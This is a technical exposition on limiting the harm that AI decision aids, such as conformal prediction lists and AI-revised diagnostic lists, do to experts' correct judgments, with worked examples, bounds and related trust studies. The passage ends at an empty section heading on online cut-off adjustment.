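*h*(λ) = P(*Ŷ*(1) = *Y* and *Y* ∉ *C*(λ))

The harm is the probability that a person's unaided answer is right but missing from the list. A researcher can estimate it from people's unaided answers, the true labels and the lists that the classifier would have produced, so nobody needs to have used the aid.

The weaker assumption gives a range instead of a single value. Suppose people label 1,000 photographs and get 771 right without help. Suppose also that the list they must choose from leaves out the true label for 60 of the 1,000.

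| | True label on the list | True label missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 741 | 30 | 771 |
| Wrong alone | 199 | 30 | 229 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

The 30 people in the top row whose answer is missing from the list are certain to be harmed, because they must choose from the list. This conclusion needs neither assumption. Any further harm must come from the 741 people whose list includes the correct answer, if some of them still choose wrongly.

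We cannot observe how many do, but we can limit the number. Everyone in this group would be wrong with a list that includes the truth. By interventional monotonicity, a list that includes the truth produces no more wrong answers than people give alone, and for these 940 photographs they give 199. So the harm lies between 30 and 30 + 199 = 229 cases, or between 3% and 22.9%. In symbols:

P(*Ŷ*(1) = *Y*, *Y* ∉ *C*(λ)) ≤ *h*(λ) ≤ P(*Ŷ*(1) = *Y*, *Y* ∉ *C*(λ)) + P(*Ŷ*(1) ≠ *Y*, *Y* ∈ *C*(λ))

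Under counterfactual monotonicity, the harm equals the lower end of this range, so an estimate that assumes monotonicity is too low if the assumption is false.

### Choosing a threshold for a harm limit

To choose list lengths that keep the harm below a limit α, Straitouri and colleagues use conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and others developed as an extension of conformal prediction. Conformal prediction limits how often a list misses the truth, while conformal risk control limits the average of any loss that never increases as the list grows. Here the loss is 1 if the person was right alone and the list leaves out the truth, and 0 otherwise. Leaving out the truth adds no loss when the person would have been wrong anyway, so the lists can be shorter than a limit on all misses would allow. In the table above, coverage is 94%, but the harm (under counterfactual monotonicity)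 is only 3%.

The method needs *n* past cases with a true label and an unaided answer. For each threshold, count the cases in which the person was right and the list would have left out the truth, and call the number *k*(λ). Then take the smallest λ for which

(*k*(λ) + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

With 199 past cases and α = 0.05, the left side has to be at most 10/200, so the rule allows nine harmed cases. With α = 0.01, it allows one. With fewer than 99 past cases, no shortened list qualifies at α = 0.01, even one with zero harmed cases.

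The added 1 counts the next, unseen case as one in which the list harms the person. Suppose we could instead include that case's actual loss and pick the smallest threshold at which the losses among all *n* + 1 cases average at most α. If the cases are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss is also at most α. The real rule counts the new case as a harm whether or not it is one, so its threshold is at least as high. Its lists are therefore at least as long, and its losses can't be larger.

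Under counterfactual monotonicity, if one threshold keeps harm within the limit, every higher threshold does too, so the designer can choose the most accurate of them. Like ordinary coverage, the guarantee holds only on average over new cases and draws of the past cases. Straitouri and colleagues warn that the harm could fall unevenly across demographic groups. They also count every wrong answer as equally bad, although some mistakes are much more serious than others.

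Because α is a share of all cases, the share of correct judgments that the aid may turn into wrong ones is larger than α. In the main experiment, people working alone were right 77.1% of the time. A limit of α = 0.05 therefore allows the aid to turn up to 0.05/0.771, or about 6.5%, of their correct judgments into wrong ones, and α = 0.01 allows about 1.3%.

The gap widens as people become less accurate. For novices who are right in 40% of cases, α = 0.05 permits the loss of one correct judgment in eight. For people who are right in 5% of cases, it permits the loss of all of them. To limit the loss to a fixed share of correct judgments, a designer has to set α to that share multiplied by people's unaided accuracy. A single value of α therefore protects experts better than it protects beginners.

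### Accuracy against harm

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) had used the first, ImageNet16H, to study how best to combine human and machine predictions. ImageNet16H contains 32,431 unaided predictions by 145 people about 1,200 photographs in 16 categories, each photograph with four levels of added noise. According to *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, which analyses the same data, people outperform the classifiers at the lowest noise level, and most of the classifiers outperform people at the highest. Straitouri and colleagues left out the highest level, where people did poorly.

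The researchers built lists with five classifiers. In each of 50 runs, they set the threshold on a random tenth of the photographs and measured the results on the rest. Participants in ImageNet16H had not seen lists, so the researchers used a statistical model of which labels people confuse to estimate accuracy with lists. In the second dataset, ImageNet16H-PS, participants had chosen from lists. Their measured accuracy differed somewhat from the model's estimates but followed the same trend.

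Every threshold below 1 caused some harm, with all five classifiers and on both datasets. The method usually chose thresholds that kept the estimated harm within the limit, but it also tended to rule out some that would have met it. This happened less with more past cases. At the third noise level, with harm limited to 1% of cases (α = 0.01), the most accurate thresholds exceeded the limit, so meeting it meant accepting more errors overall.

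The trade-off between accuracy and harm depends on how hard the task is. There was hardly any trade-off at the two lower noise levels, where people working alone were right 90% and 86% of the time.

Only some of these findings depend on counterfactual monotonicity, which can't be tested. The researchers calculated harm as the share of cases in which the unaided answer was right but missing from the list. This share is a lower bound on the true harm whether or not monotonicity holds, so if it is above 1%, the true harm is too. The findings that every restriction harms someone and that the most accurate systems break the 1% limit therefore don't need the assumption, although identifying the most accurate systems does rely on the accuracy estimates. Concluding that the chosen thresholds keep harm within the limit does require monotonicity.

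If the method relies on the testable assumption instead, it must control the upper bound, which has two parts. As the lists grow, one part shrinks because fewer lists omit the correct answer, while the other grows because more of the people who were wrong on their own have the correct answer on their list. The method therefore splits the harm limit between the two parts and looks for a range of thresholds that keeps each part within its share.

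For VGG19, the most accurate of the five classifiers at the third noise level, the upper bound on harm was about 23% at every threshold, even at λ = 1, where the list leaves nothing out and the true harm is zero. With a full list, the bound equals the share of cases that people get wrong alone, which was 22.9%. No threshold could therefore guarantee that harm would stay within 5%, let alone 1%. Straitouri and colleagues advise caution about using counterfactual monotonicity in high-stakes work and acknowledge that the gap between the bounds is often large. A hospital would have to choose between a useful limit that rests on an assumption nobody can check and a better-supported limit that is too loose to be much use.

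The same 23% can be used to work out how much harm the shortest lists would do. With one label on every list, people would just repeat the classifier's top answer, so accuracy with VGG19 would rise from 77.1% to 84.6%, and the gains would exceed the losses by 7.5 points. For one-label lists, the upper bound of about 23% is also exactly the losses plus the gains, because everyone who was wrong alone and has the truth on the list must now be right. The gains would therefore be roughly 15 points and the losses roughly 8. Replacing people's judgment with the classifier's would correct about two thirds of their errors and spoil about a tenth of their correct answers.

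AlexNet, the weakest classifier, was right on only 69.1% of the photographs. One-label lists from AlexNet would lower people's accuracy by 8 points, so they would harm people in at least 8% of cases.

All of this evidence comes from lay people looking at pictures of everyday things. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez note that their study cost £7,150 without any domain experts, and that similar studies with doctors would be far more expensive. Results might differ with real diagnoses because doctors know things about a patient that the classifier does not, and a compulsory list would stop them from using that knowledge when it pointed to an unlisted disease.

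### Estimating harm before deployment

Straitouri and colleagues start with the answer a person gives without the AI's help. This reverses the comparison made by Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), who argued that AI systems need a counterfactual notion of harm.

Averaged over the same people and cases, the two definitions give the same number in the causal model, which is the probability of being right alone and wrong with the list. But the reversal greatly changes the evidence a researcher has to collect. Suppose a clinic has already made the lists compulsory, and one patient's list leaves out the true disease. The doctor has to give a wrong answer, and the record doesn't show whether she would have been right without the list. From such records the clinic could count how often its lists left out the true disease, but not how often they kept a doctor from giving an answer she would have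 gotten right.

Records from before the classifier was introduced contain the diagnoses that doctors made without it. The clinic can run the classifier on these old cases and count the correct diagnoses that its lists would have excluded. The clinic can then reject a harmful threshold before using it with any patient.

This works only while the old records describe the people who will use the aid. Straitouri and colleagues assume that cases and human predictions come from a fixed distribution. If doctors lose practice after a few years of choosing from short lists, their unaided accuracy falls, and the old records no longer show what they would do alone.

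### Assuming that correct advice does no harm

Counterfactual monotonicity is, in effect, the assumption that a list can do no harm as long as it includes the correct answer. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, July 2026) makes a similar assumption about single predictions. The paper studies what a hospital can conclude when it has run a randomised trial of one model and wants to replace it with a newer version, since it can't run a trial for every update.

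Their assumption, counterfactual correctness, is that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one would have. If *z* is a patient's true diagnosis and *z′* is any other, then

outcome(prediction *z*) ≥ outcome(prediction *z′*)

for that patient. The outcome here is something like survival, and not simply whether the doctor's answer was right. For alarm systems, Zhang and colleagues treat silence as a neutral prediction, after which people act as if there were no AI. The assumption then implies that a justified alarm never does worse than leaving the doctor alone.

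A trial that randomly chose which of two models' predictions each patient's doctor saw could refute this assumption. For some patients with pneumonia, one model might give the correct diagnosis while the other suggests bronchitis. If the patients whose doctors saw the correct prediction fared worse on average, the assumption would be false. This might happen if doctors distrusted the model so much that they tended to act against its predictions.

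Zhang and colleagues point out that passing the test does not prove the assumption. The test compares averages, while the assumption covers every patient. If correct predictions help 20 patients in 100 and hurt 10, the average improves and the assumption passes the test, even though it is false for those 10. Interventional and counterfactual monotonicity differ in the same way. The assumption might also hold for the models in the trial but fail for later ones.

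Zhang and colleagues also assume that people trust a model more when it performs better and so follow it more readily. Its correct predictions then do more good, and its incorrect ones do more damage. If so, a better model would make fewer errors, but each would be more likely to turn a correct judgment into a wrong one. The compulsory lists avoid this problem because people must choose from them however much they trust the classifier.

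The researchers use these assumptions to calculate a range for the new model's average outcome. When the new model is right and a trial model was wrong, the new outcome should be at least as good as the one recorded in the trial. It should be no better when the new model is wrong and a trial model was right. If the trial offers no useful comparison, they use the worst and best possible outcomes as the limits of the range.

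The researchers tested this on simulated judges, using data from an experiment in which real judges saw risk scores before setting bail. In one simulation, the experiment's model raised an alert for 28.1% of defendants, and the new model did so for 80.2%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the range for the new model ran from 0.43 to 0.76, which included the true value of 0.73 and was less than half as wide as the range from an earlier method. The researchers had programmed the simulated judges to require bail more often after an alert, so the simulation shows how much the assumptions narrow the range, but not whether real judges would satisfy them.

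## An AI that revises the human's own list: the requirement and the best set

With a compulsory list, the AI goes first and the person chooses from the options it leaves. Noorani and colleagues reverse this order in a framework they published in October 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The human proposes a list H, and the AI turns it into a final list C. If a doctor lists pneumonia and embolism (a blood clot in the lung), the AI can prune her list by removing either diagnosis and augment it by adding diagnoses she left out.

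If Y is the true label, the AI has to satisfy two requirements:

- coverage preservation: P(Y ∉ C | Y ∈ H) < ε
- complementarity: P(Y ∈ C | Y ∉ H) ≥ 1 − δ

With ε = 0.05, the AI may remove the true diagnosis in fewer than 5 of every 100 cases in which the doctor had listed it. With 1 − δ = 0.70, it must add the true diagnosis in at least 70 of every 100 cases in which she had missed it. An AI that always listed every possible diagnosis would satisfy both requirements but would not help the doctor, so Noorani and colleagues look for the rule that satisfies them with the smallest expected number of diagnoses on the final list, E|C|.

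"Complementarity" usually means that a human and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. Noorani and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others which found that such teams do worse, on average, than the better of their two members, and they note that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a team will do better. Their own version of complementarity is less ambitious. It concerns only whether the final list contains the truth, which a designer can guarantee.

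The human also has less to do in this framework than in some alternatives. In "agreement protocols", people and models exchange probabilities until their estimates are close, whereas here the doctor only has to write a list. "Learning to defer" assigns each case to either the human or the model, so it does not combine their judgments.

### Both lists on record

Asking the doctor for H before the AI acts removes the difficulty that led Straitouri and colleagues to their untestable assumption. Once the clinic learns a patient's true diagnosis, it can check its records to see whether H contained that diagnosis and whether the AI's revised list did.

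The clinic can also test a stricter or more lenient rule on old records, because a different rule would not have changed H and the clinic can recompute C.

This works only if the AI's output has not influenced the human's list. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) points out that the separation no longer holds when the AI intervenes repeatedly in one case, because its earlier lists influence what the human proposes next. Even in a single round, a doctor who expects the AI to add what she leaves out may write a shorter list than she would without it.

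### The argument from trust

Noorani and colleagues justify coverage preservation by an argument about trust, which has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The collaboration needs the expert, since the final list starts from hers.
2. An expert engages only if she trusts the collaboration.
3. She trusts it only if the AI does not degrade her good judgments.
4. Therefore the AI must rarely do so.

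The first premise holds by construction, although a doctor whose hospital requires a list could still write it carelessly. The other two are claims about how people behave, and several recent experiments are relevant to them.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test. Psychology students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. In the third experiment, the model argued for the right answer in either all or none of the first four conversations. The fifth conversation was always about the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the model always argued against the student, so anyone it persuaded gave up a correct answer.

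| | Persuaded after four right answers from the model | Persuaded after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the truth after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn the truth | 38% | 48% |

Students became much harder to mislead once they found out that the model had misled them, as the third premise predicts. Those who did not find out kept trusting it, since the difference between 38% and 48% is within sampling error. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated the consistently wrong model as wrong somewhat more often than the consistently right one, yet the two models persuaded them equally often. People also trusted the model highly at first and lost trust as they saw evidence of error, so they did not wait for proof that it was safe before engaging with it.

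People often don't change their estimate of an AI's accuracy, even after immediate feedback. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people. After each decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right, then used a slider to estimate how often it would be right in future. In 67.3% of cases they left their estimate unchanged. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have changed their minds too slightly to bother moving the slider.

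*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured engagement as willingness to pay for an AI tool. The 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, then bid for the chance to use it on a task that paid $0.50 if the tool succeeded. The average bid fell only slightly as errors increased, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. A participant who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five.

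These participants were mostly lay people, whereas the argument is about experts. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a study in which 59 nurses and nine physicians read 21 written cases, each with an AI recommendation. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong, and the clinicians accepted half of those. Although they were told after each case whether the recommendation had been correct, their trust fell by only about half a point on a seven-point scale from the first case to the last, and the decline appeared in only one of the two series of cases.

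Some experts, however, rarely take an AI's advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment in which dermatologists who were wrong adopted the AI's correct advice in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). They gave up a correct judgment for wrong advice in 82 of 569 cases (14%). They therefore gained little from the aid and were still harmed by it. A guarantee against harm might have made them more willing to listen. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, found reports of trust collapsing after errors and of clinicians continuing to accept incorrect recommendations.

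An expert may also refuse an aid because she will have to answer for its mistakes. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) reports that when an AI helped a human advisor, people lost trust mainly in the advisor after errors, and gave the AI little or no credit for the errors it helped to correct. A doctor who lets software strike the right diagnosis from her list can likewise expect to lose more trust than the software does. That gives her a reason to demand a limit on such errors even if she would tolerate them herself.

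The argument from trust is therefore weak as a prediction, because experts often use aids that mislead them, especially when they do not find out. The better case for coverage preservation is that the harm matters whether or not it drives anyone away. The limit on harm is more important when people do not notice the harm, since they cannot protect themselves by giving up the aid. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, another review, found that clinicians often could not tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

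Zhang and colleagues assume that trust makes the remaining errors more harmful. The 67% in the table also fits this assumption, since those students had seen the model be right four times in a row.

### The price of one more label

To find the shortest lists that satisfy both requirements, suppose for now that the AI knows p(y|x), the true probability of diagnosis y for a patient with features x. Adding y to that patient's list makes it one label longer, and y is the correct diagnosis with probability p(y|x). Including a correct y counts only towards coverage preservation if the doctor had proposed it, and only towards complementarity if she had not. The designer can therefore choose proposed and unproposed labels separately, in each case using as few labels as possible to include the correct diagnosis often enough to meet the corresponding requirement.

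Suppose the doctor proposes embolism for two equally common kinds of patient, and its probability is 0.06 for one kind and 0.12 for the other. A rule that keeps embolism only for the 0.06 patients is wasteful, because keeping it only for the 0.12 patients would leave the lists just as long on average, and the kept label would be correct twice as often. The best rule therefore never drops a proposed label while keeping a less probable one for another patient, which means it applies one probability cut-off to all proposed labels. By the same reasoning, it applies one cut-off to all unproposed labels.

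Noorani and colleagues derive the cut-offs by putting a price on coverage. Let λ₁ be the number of labels that one captured truth is worth among proposed labels, and λ₂ the corresponding number among unproposed labels. Both are at least zero. The rule should then minimise

E|C| − λ₁ [P(Y ∈ C, Y ∈ H) − (1 − ε) P(Y ∈ H)] − λ₂ [P(Y ∈ C, Y ∉ H) − (1 − δ) P(Y ∉ H)]

Each square bracket is the amount by which the rule exceeds one of the requirements. Adding y to the list of a patient with features x changes the total, per such patient, by

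- 1 − λ₁ p(y|x) if the doctor proposed y
- 1 − λ₂ p(y|x) if she did not

The 1 is the cost of a longer list, and the other term is the value of the coverage it buys. The label belongs on the list when the change is zero or negative, which means that p(y|x) must be at least 1/λ₁ for a proposed label and at least 1/λ₂ for a new one. Written with the non-conformity score 1 − p(y|x), the best final list is

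C(x) = {y : 1 − p(y|x) ≤ b if y ∈ H, and 1 − p(y|x) ≤ a if y ∉ H}

where b = 1 − 1/λ₁ and a = 1 − 1/λ₂. The cut-off b governs pruning and a governs augmentation. If the human always proposed every label, or always proposed none, only one cut-off would matter, and the rule would reduce to the ordinary prediction set.

Searching all possible lists for all possible patients would be infeasible, so the proof first allows a label to be partly on a list, with a weight between 0 and 1. This turns the search into a linear program, whose dual variables can be found first and the lists afterwards. The solution gives every label a weight of 0 or 1, so it is an ordinary list. The proof does not cover ties. If many patients have a label exactly at the cut-off, including it for all of them may exceed the requirement, and leaving it out for all of them may fail to meet it, so the ideal rule would include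 it for some of them at random.

### Five possible diagnoses

Suppose a patient has a cough and a fever, and the doctor proposes pneumonia and embolism. Let b be 0.92 for the labels she proposed and a be 0.70 for new ones.

| Diagnosis | Probability | Score | Proposed? | Cut-off | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 0.45 | 0.55 | no | 0.70 | added |
| Pneumonia | 0.25 | 0.75 | yes | 0.92 | kept |
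| Bronchitis | 0.15 | 0.85 | no | 0.70 | left out |
| Embolism | 0.10 | 0.90 | yes | 0.92 | kept |
| Other | 0.05 | 0.95 | no | 0.70 | left out |

The final list is flu, pneumonia and embolism. It includes embolism and omits bronchitis, which is more probable, because the doctor named embolism. Pneumonia is also on the list only because she named it, since its score of 0.75 would have been too high for a new label.

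A cut-off of 0.92 corresponds to λ₁ = 1/0.08 = 12.5, so the designer will accept up to 12.5 labels to save one true diagnosis that the doctor had listed. Keeping embolism for ten patients like this one adds ten labels and saves one true diagnosis on average, which is within the limit, so embolism stays. The cut-off for new labels corresponds to λ₂ = 1/0.30, or about 3.3. Bronchitis would require about 6.7 labels for each true diagnosis it recovered, which is over that limit, so it is left out.

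Lowering b to 0.85 reduces λ₁ to about 6.7, and embolism drops off the list. For this patient, the doctor's list had a 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35 probability of containing the true diagnosis, and dropping embolism lowers that by 0.10. If her list did contain the true diagnosis, the chance that the AI removed it is 0.10/0.35, or 29%. A rule can do this to one patient and still keep the average below ε = 0.05 if it removes much less probability from other patients' lists.

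If b is set to 1, the AI never prunes the doctor's list, so it can't remove a correct diagnosis that she had proposed, and the harm is exactly zero for every patient. However, the lists get longer. If a cautious doctor had proposed everything except flu, the AI would add flu and return all five diagnoses, which rules nothing out. With b = 0.85, it would return flu, pneumonia and bronchitis.

Zero harm is therefore always achievable, and choosing an ε above zero means letting the AI spoil some correct judgments in exchange for shorter lists. The argument from trust doesn't support that choice. Noorani and colleagues write that collaboration should not make the outcome worse "in the worst case", which taken literally rules out any pruning. The reason to prune has to be the burden of long lists, such as unnecessary tests or demands on a doctor's time.

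The theorem does not require the cut-off b to be higher than the cut-off a. If the designer tolerates a lot of harm but demands a high recovery rate, b can fall below a. With b = 0.85 and a = 0.92, the AI would add embolism to a doctor's list if she had left it off and remove it if she had included it. An expert who noticed this would have good reason to leave her real suspicions off the list.

### When both requirements hold and coverage falls

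Let h be the human's coverage, the share of cases in which H contains the truth. If the AI meets both limits exactly, the coverage of the final list is

P(Y ∈ C) = (1 − ε) h + (1 − δ)(1 − h)

The first term comes from the correct answers that the human listed and the AI kept, and the second from those that she missed and the AI recovered. As an example, suppose an excellent doctor with h = 0.95 sees 2,000 patients, with ε = 0.05 and a recovery rate of 0.70.

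| | Patients | Truth on the final list |
|---|---|---|
| Truth on the doctor's list | 1,900 | 1,805 |
| Truth missing from the doctor's list | 100 | 70 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,875 |

The AI meets both requirements but makes the doctor's list less likely to include the correct diagnosis. It adds the correct diagnosis for 70 patients and removes it for 95, so the final list includes it for 1,875 of the 2,000 patients (93.75%), compared with 95% for the doctor's own list.

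Coverage does not fall as long as the AI recovers at least as many truths as it loses:

(1 − δ)(1 − h) ≥ ε h

For this doctor, ε could be at most 0.70 × 0.05/0.95, or about 3.7%. If ε stayed at 5%, the AI would have to recover 95% of the diagnoses she missed. The limit on harm has to be stricter when the human is more often right.

| Human coverage | Largest ε with a 70% recovery rate | Largest ε with a 90% recovery rate |
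|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17.5% | 22.5% |
| 90% | 7.8% | 10.0% |
| 95% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| 99% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

A single ε for a whole hospital would therefore help its weaker diagnosticians but could hurt its best ones, the people the argument from trust was meant to persuade. A designer can easily fix this by estimating h from the same records that show the AI's losses and choosing ε to fit.

Noorani and colleagues count a collaboration as successful if it improves either coverage or list length without making the other significantly worse, so it can succeed even when coverage falls. A doctor might accept a 1.25-point drop in coverage if her lists became half as long. But she should know that she is making that trade, and she could not learn this from the two requirements alone.

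### When the doctor knows something the AI does not

The theorem ranks labels by p(y|x), where x is the information the AI has. If x contained everything relevant that anyone knew about the patient, the doctor's list would add nothing. In the example, replacing embolism with bronchitis would then raise the probability that the list contains the true diagnosis from 0.80 to 0.85 without changing its length. Across all patients, a single cut-off on p(y|x) for all labels would likewise give the shortest lists for any total coverage, and treating the doctor's labels differently could only make them longer.

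Noorani and colleagues report that the final lists in their tests were shorter than those the AI could produce alone at the same coverage. If so, the human lists must carry information that the AI's probabilities lack. Noorani and colleagues also give this as the reason to collaborate, since experts have domain knowledge that data do not capture.

In that situation, p(y|x) is the wrong probability. Suppose that of 100 patients with the symptoms in the example, ten have an embolism. The doctor talks to each patient and learns who has recently had surgery or taken a long flight, both of which make clots more likely. She lists embolism for nine of the ten who have it and for nine of the 90 who do not, so half of the 18 patients for whom she lists it have it. The AI, which sees only the symptoms, gives each of them a probability of 0.10. With b = 0.85, it removes embolism from all 18 lists and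 loses nine correct diagnoses, although its probabilities implied a loss of about two.

The rule should use p(y|x, H), the probability of the diagnosis given both what the AI sees and what the doctor proposed, in place of p(y|x). The derivation is otherwise unchanged. Noorani and colleagues write the human's list as H(x), a function of what the AI sees. Under that assumption, the two probabilities are equal and the theorem is correct as stated. When the doctor has other sources of information, the probabilities differ, and the rule that uses p(y|x) no longer gives the shortest possible lists.

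Having two cut-offs partly makes up for this, because a proposed label can have a looser cut-off than a new one. But every proposed label gets the same advantage. In the example, the doctor's naming embolism raises its probability fivefold, while her naming flu in midwinter might barely raise the probability of flu.

As with ordinary prediction sets, cut-offs set from past cases keep their guarantees even when the probabilities are wrong, though the lists get longer. Hullman and colleagues, who discuss this kind of private knowledge in general terms, suggest building a predictor calibrated with respect to both the human's predictions and the AI's. That would need many past cases with the doctors' own lists attached, and the predictor would become less accurate if doctors changed how they made their lists, for example by writing "embolism" more readily.

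### Harms outside the limit

Coverage preservation does not count cases like that of the dermatologist who switched from psoriasis to eczema after the AI added eczema to her list. The goal of short lists discourages additions, but complementarity requires some, and they will often be wrong. Jones and colleagues also tested a message naming one answer as correct, with no conversation or reasons. It led 6% to 25% of students to abandon a correct answer they were very sure of, depending on the model's record and whether the students had feedback. An extra label on a list puts less pressure on a doctor than that message put on the students, but she may also be less sure of her answer.

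Noorani and colleagues leave out the doctor's final choice because they treat the list itself as the outcome of the collaboration. That fits a case where someone acts on every label, for example by running a test for each. In most clinics, somebody has to pick one diagnosis or treatment, and Hullman and colleagues argue that a prediction set gives poor guidance for this, because it does not say which of its labels are more credible. They describe several strategies that people might follow. Applied to flu, pneumonia and embolism, these lead to different decisions:

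- A doctor who already had pneumonia in mind checks that it is on the list and keeps it.
- A doctor who treats everything on the list as equally likely chooses pneumonia a third of the time.
- A doctor who guards against the worst outcome orders a scan for embolism.

The list is equally valid in all three cases. If the patient has pneumonia and the doctor would have diagnosed it without the AI, the first strategy does not harm the patient, but the second usually does.

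Hullman and colleagues describe a proof by Kiyani, one of the framework's authors, and others that supports the cautious strategy. It shows that a person who knows only the list and its coverage, and who wants to limit her worst losses, should choose the action whose worst result over the listed labels is least bad. But this strategy makes pruning more dangerous, because she no longer guards against anything the AI has removed. Some clinicians interviewed in an earlier study said they would use prediction sets to rule out critical conditions before starting a risky treatment, so they would take the absence of an embolism from the set, for example, as a reason to go ahead.

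Neither ε nor the length of the list reflects how serious a condition is, so striking out an embolism counts the same as striking out a cold. Hullman and colleagues criticise accuracy for the same reason, noting that a doctor may be right to follow up a possible melanoma even when psoriasis is more likely, because a delay would do much more harm if it were melanoma. They suggest that designers might reverse the usual order by first securing a minimum level of usefulness for the decision and then maximising coverage.

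The limit is also an average, and pruning does not spread harm evenly. The AI removes the labels to which it assigns a low probability, so the patients most exposed are those with a rare disease that their doctor had recognised. The limit allows the AI to remove the correct diagnosis for 95 of the 1,900 patients whose doctor had listed it. If 100 of the 1,900 have a disease to which the AI always assigns a low probability, nearly all of these errors could fall on them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found a similar concentration of harm in teams that answered questions with the help of two AIs. The AIs misled teams in only 1.7% of the cases where the team had initially been right, but in more than 10% when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer.

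Designers can set separate limits for groups they define in advance, such as age bands or types of disease. As Hullman and colleagues note, this takes more data, and no method can guarantee coverage for each patient without assumptions about how the data arise.

Finally, the requirement counts any list that contains the truth as a correct judgment, however long the list is. A doctor who lists all five possible diagnoses therefore never counts as wrong. The AI has no diagnoses to add, so it can only prune her list to an ordinary prediction set. Whenever it removes the true diagnosis, this counts as harm to her judgment, although she hadn't made one. A colleague who names only pneumonia and is right 70% of the time gives the AI far more information, yet her coverage is 70%, compared with 100% for the first doctor.

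## Calibrating the revised list and testing it on images, diagnoses and crime rates

The best rule for revising a human's list uses two cut-offs, b for the labels the human proposed and a for the labels she left out. A designer would need the true probability of every label for every patient to set these cut-offs exactly. Noorani and colleagues instead estimate them from past cases, with an algorithm they call Collaborative Uncertainty Prediction (CUP). The offline version sets both cut-offs once, before anyone uses the aid, and the online version changes them after each case.

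### Two groups of past cases

The offline version needs past cases that the AI did not see in training, each with the human's list and the true label. It works as follows:

1. For each past case, compute the non-conformity score of the true label (one minus the probability that the model gave it).
2. Split the scores into two groups: the n₁ cases in which the human's list contained the truth, and the n₂ cases in which it did not.
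3. Multiply 1 − ε by n₁ + 1 and round up. If the result is 95, b is the 95th-smallest score in the first group.
4. Multiply 1 − δ by n₂ + 1 and round up, and find a in the second group in the same way.
5. For a new case, keep every proposed label whose score is at most b, and add every other label whose score is at most a.

This is the ordinary conformal recipe applied twice, and the same argument about ranks works within each group. If old and new cases are exchangeable, a new case in which the human's list contains the truth is one more member of the first group, and a missed case is one more member of the second. If no two scores are equal, it follows that

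1 − ε ≤ P(Y ∈ C | Y ∈ H) < 1 − ε + 1/(n₁ + 1)

1 − δ ≤ P(Y ∈ C | Y ∉ H) < 1 − δ + 1/(n₂ + 1)

The lower limits are the two requirements. They hold however poor the model is and however the human chooses her labels, as long as she keeps choosing them the same way. The upper limits show that CUP causes nearly as much harm as it is allowed to. With 999 cases in the first group and ε = 0.05, the AI removes the true label from 4.9% to 5% of the lists that contained it. A designer who chooses ε is therefore setting the harm rate the aid will have, more than a ceiling it will probably stay well below.

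### Ten missed diagnoses

Splitting the cases has a drawback, which is greatest when the human is good. Suppose a clinic has 200 past cases, and its expert's list contained the true diagnosis in 190 of them. Those 190 cases are plenty for setting b. With ε = 0.05, b is the 182nd-smallest score, and the harm rate is 9/191, or 4.7%, on average over possible samples of past cases.

Only the other ten cases can set a. Suppose the true diagnoses that the expert missed had these scores:

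0.35, 0.48, 0.55, 0.61, 0.66, 0.72, 0.79, 0.86, 0.93, 0.98

| Recovery rate wanted (1 − δ) | Rank | Cut-off a | The AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 0.72 | labels with a probability of at least 28% |
| 70% | 8 | 0.86 | labels with a probability of at least 14% |
| 90% | 10 | 0.98 | labels with a probability of at least 2% |
| 95% | 11 | infinite | every label |

There is no eleventh score, so for any δ below 1/11 (a recovery rate above about 91%) the cut-off is infinite. The AI then adds every diagnosis that the expert left out, but it still prunes the ones she proposed. For the patient with a cough and a fever, a b of 0.85 would remove embolism, one of the doctor's two diagnoses, and the final list would contain every other diagnosis.

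The clinic may well need a recovery rate this high. If an expert's lists contain the truth 95% of the time, an AI with ε = 0.05 has to recover 95% of the missed diagnoses to keep total coverage from falling. To aim for that rate without adding every label, CUP needs at least 19 missed cases. This expert would see about 380 patients before missing that many, and an expert who missed one case in a hundred would see about 1,900.

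Even a target that ten cases can reach may be missed. With a 70% target, the recovery rate averages 8/11, or about 73%, over many possible samples of ten, but the clinic has only one sample. If eight or more of its ten scores fall in the lower half of the scores of all missed cases, the cut-off will be too low and the AI will recover less than half of what the expert misses. The chance of this is about 5.5%, the same as the chance of eight or more heads in ten coin tosses. The clinic could pool the missed cases of several doctors to get a larger sample, but the guarantee would then hold on average over those doctors and might fail for any one of them.

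### Adjusting the cut-offs after every case

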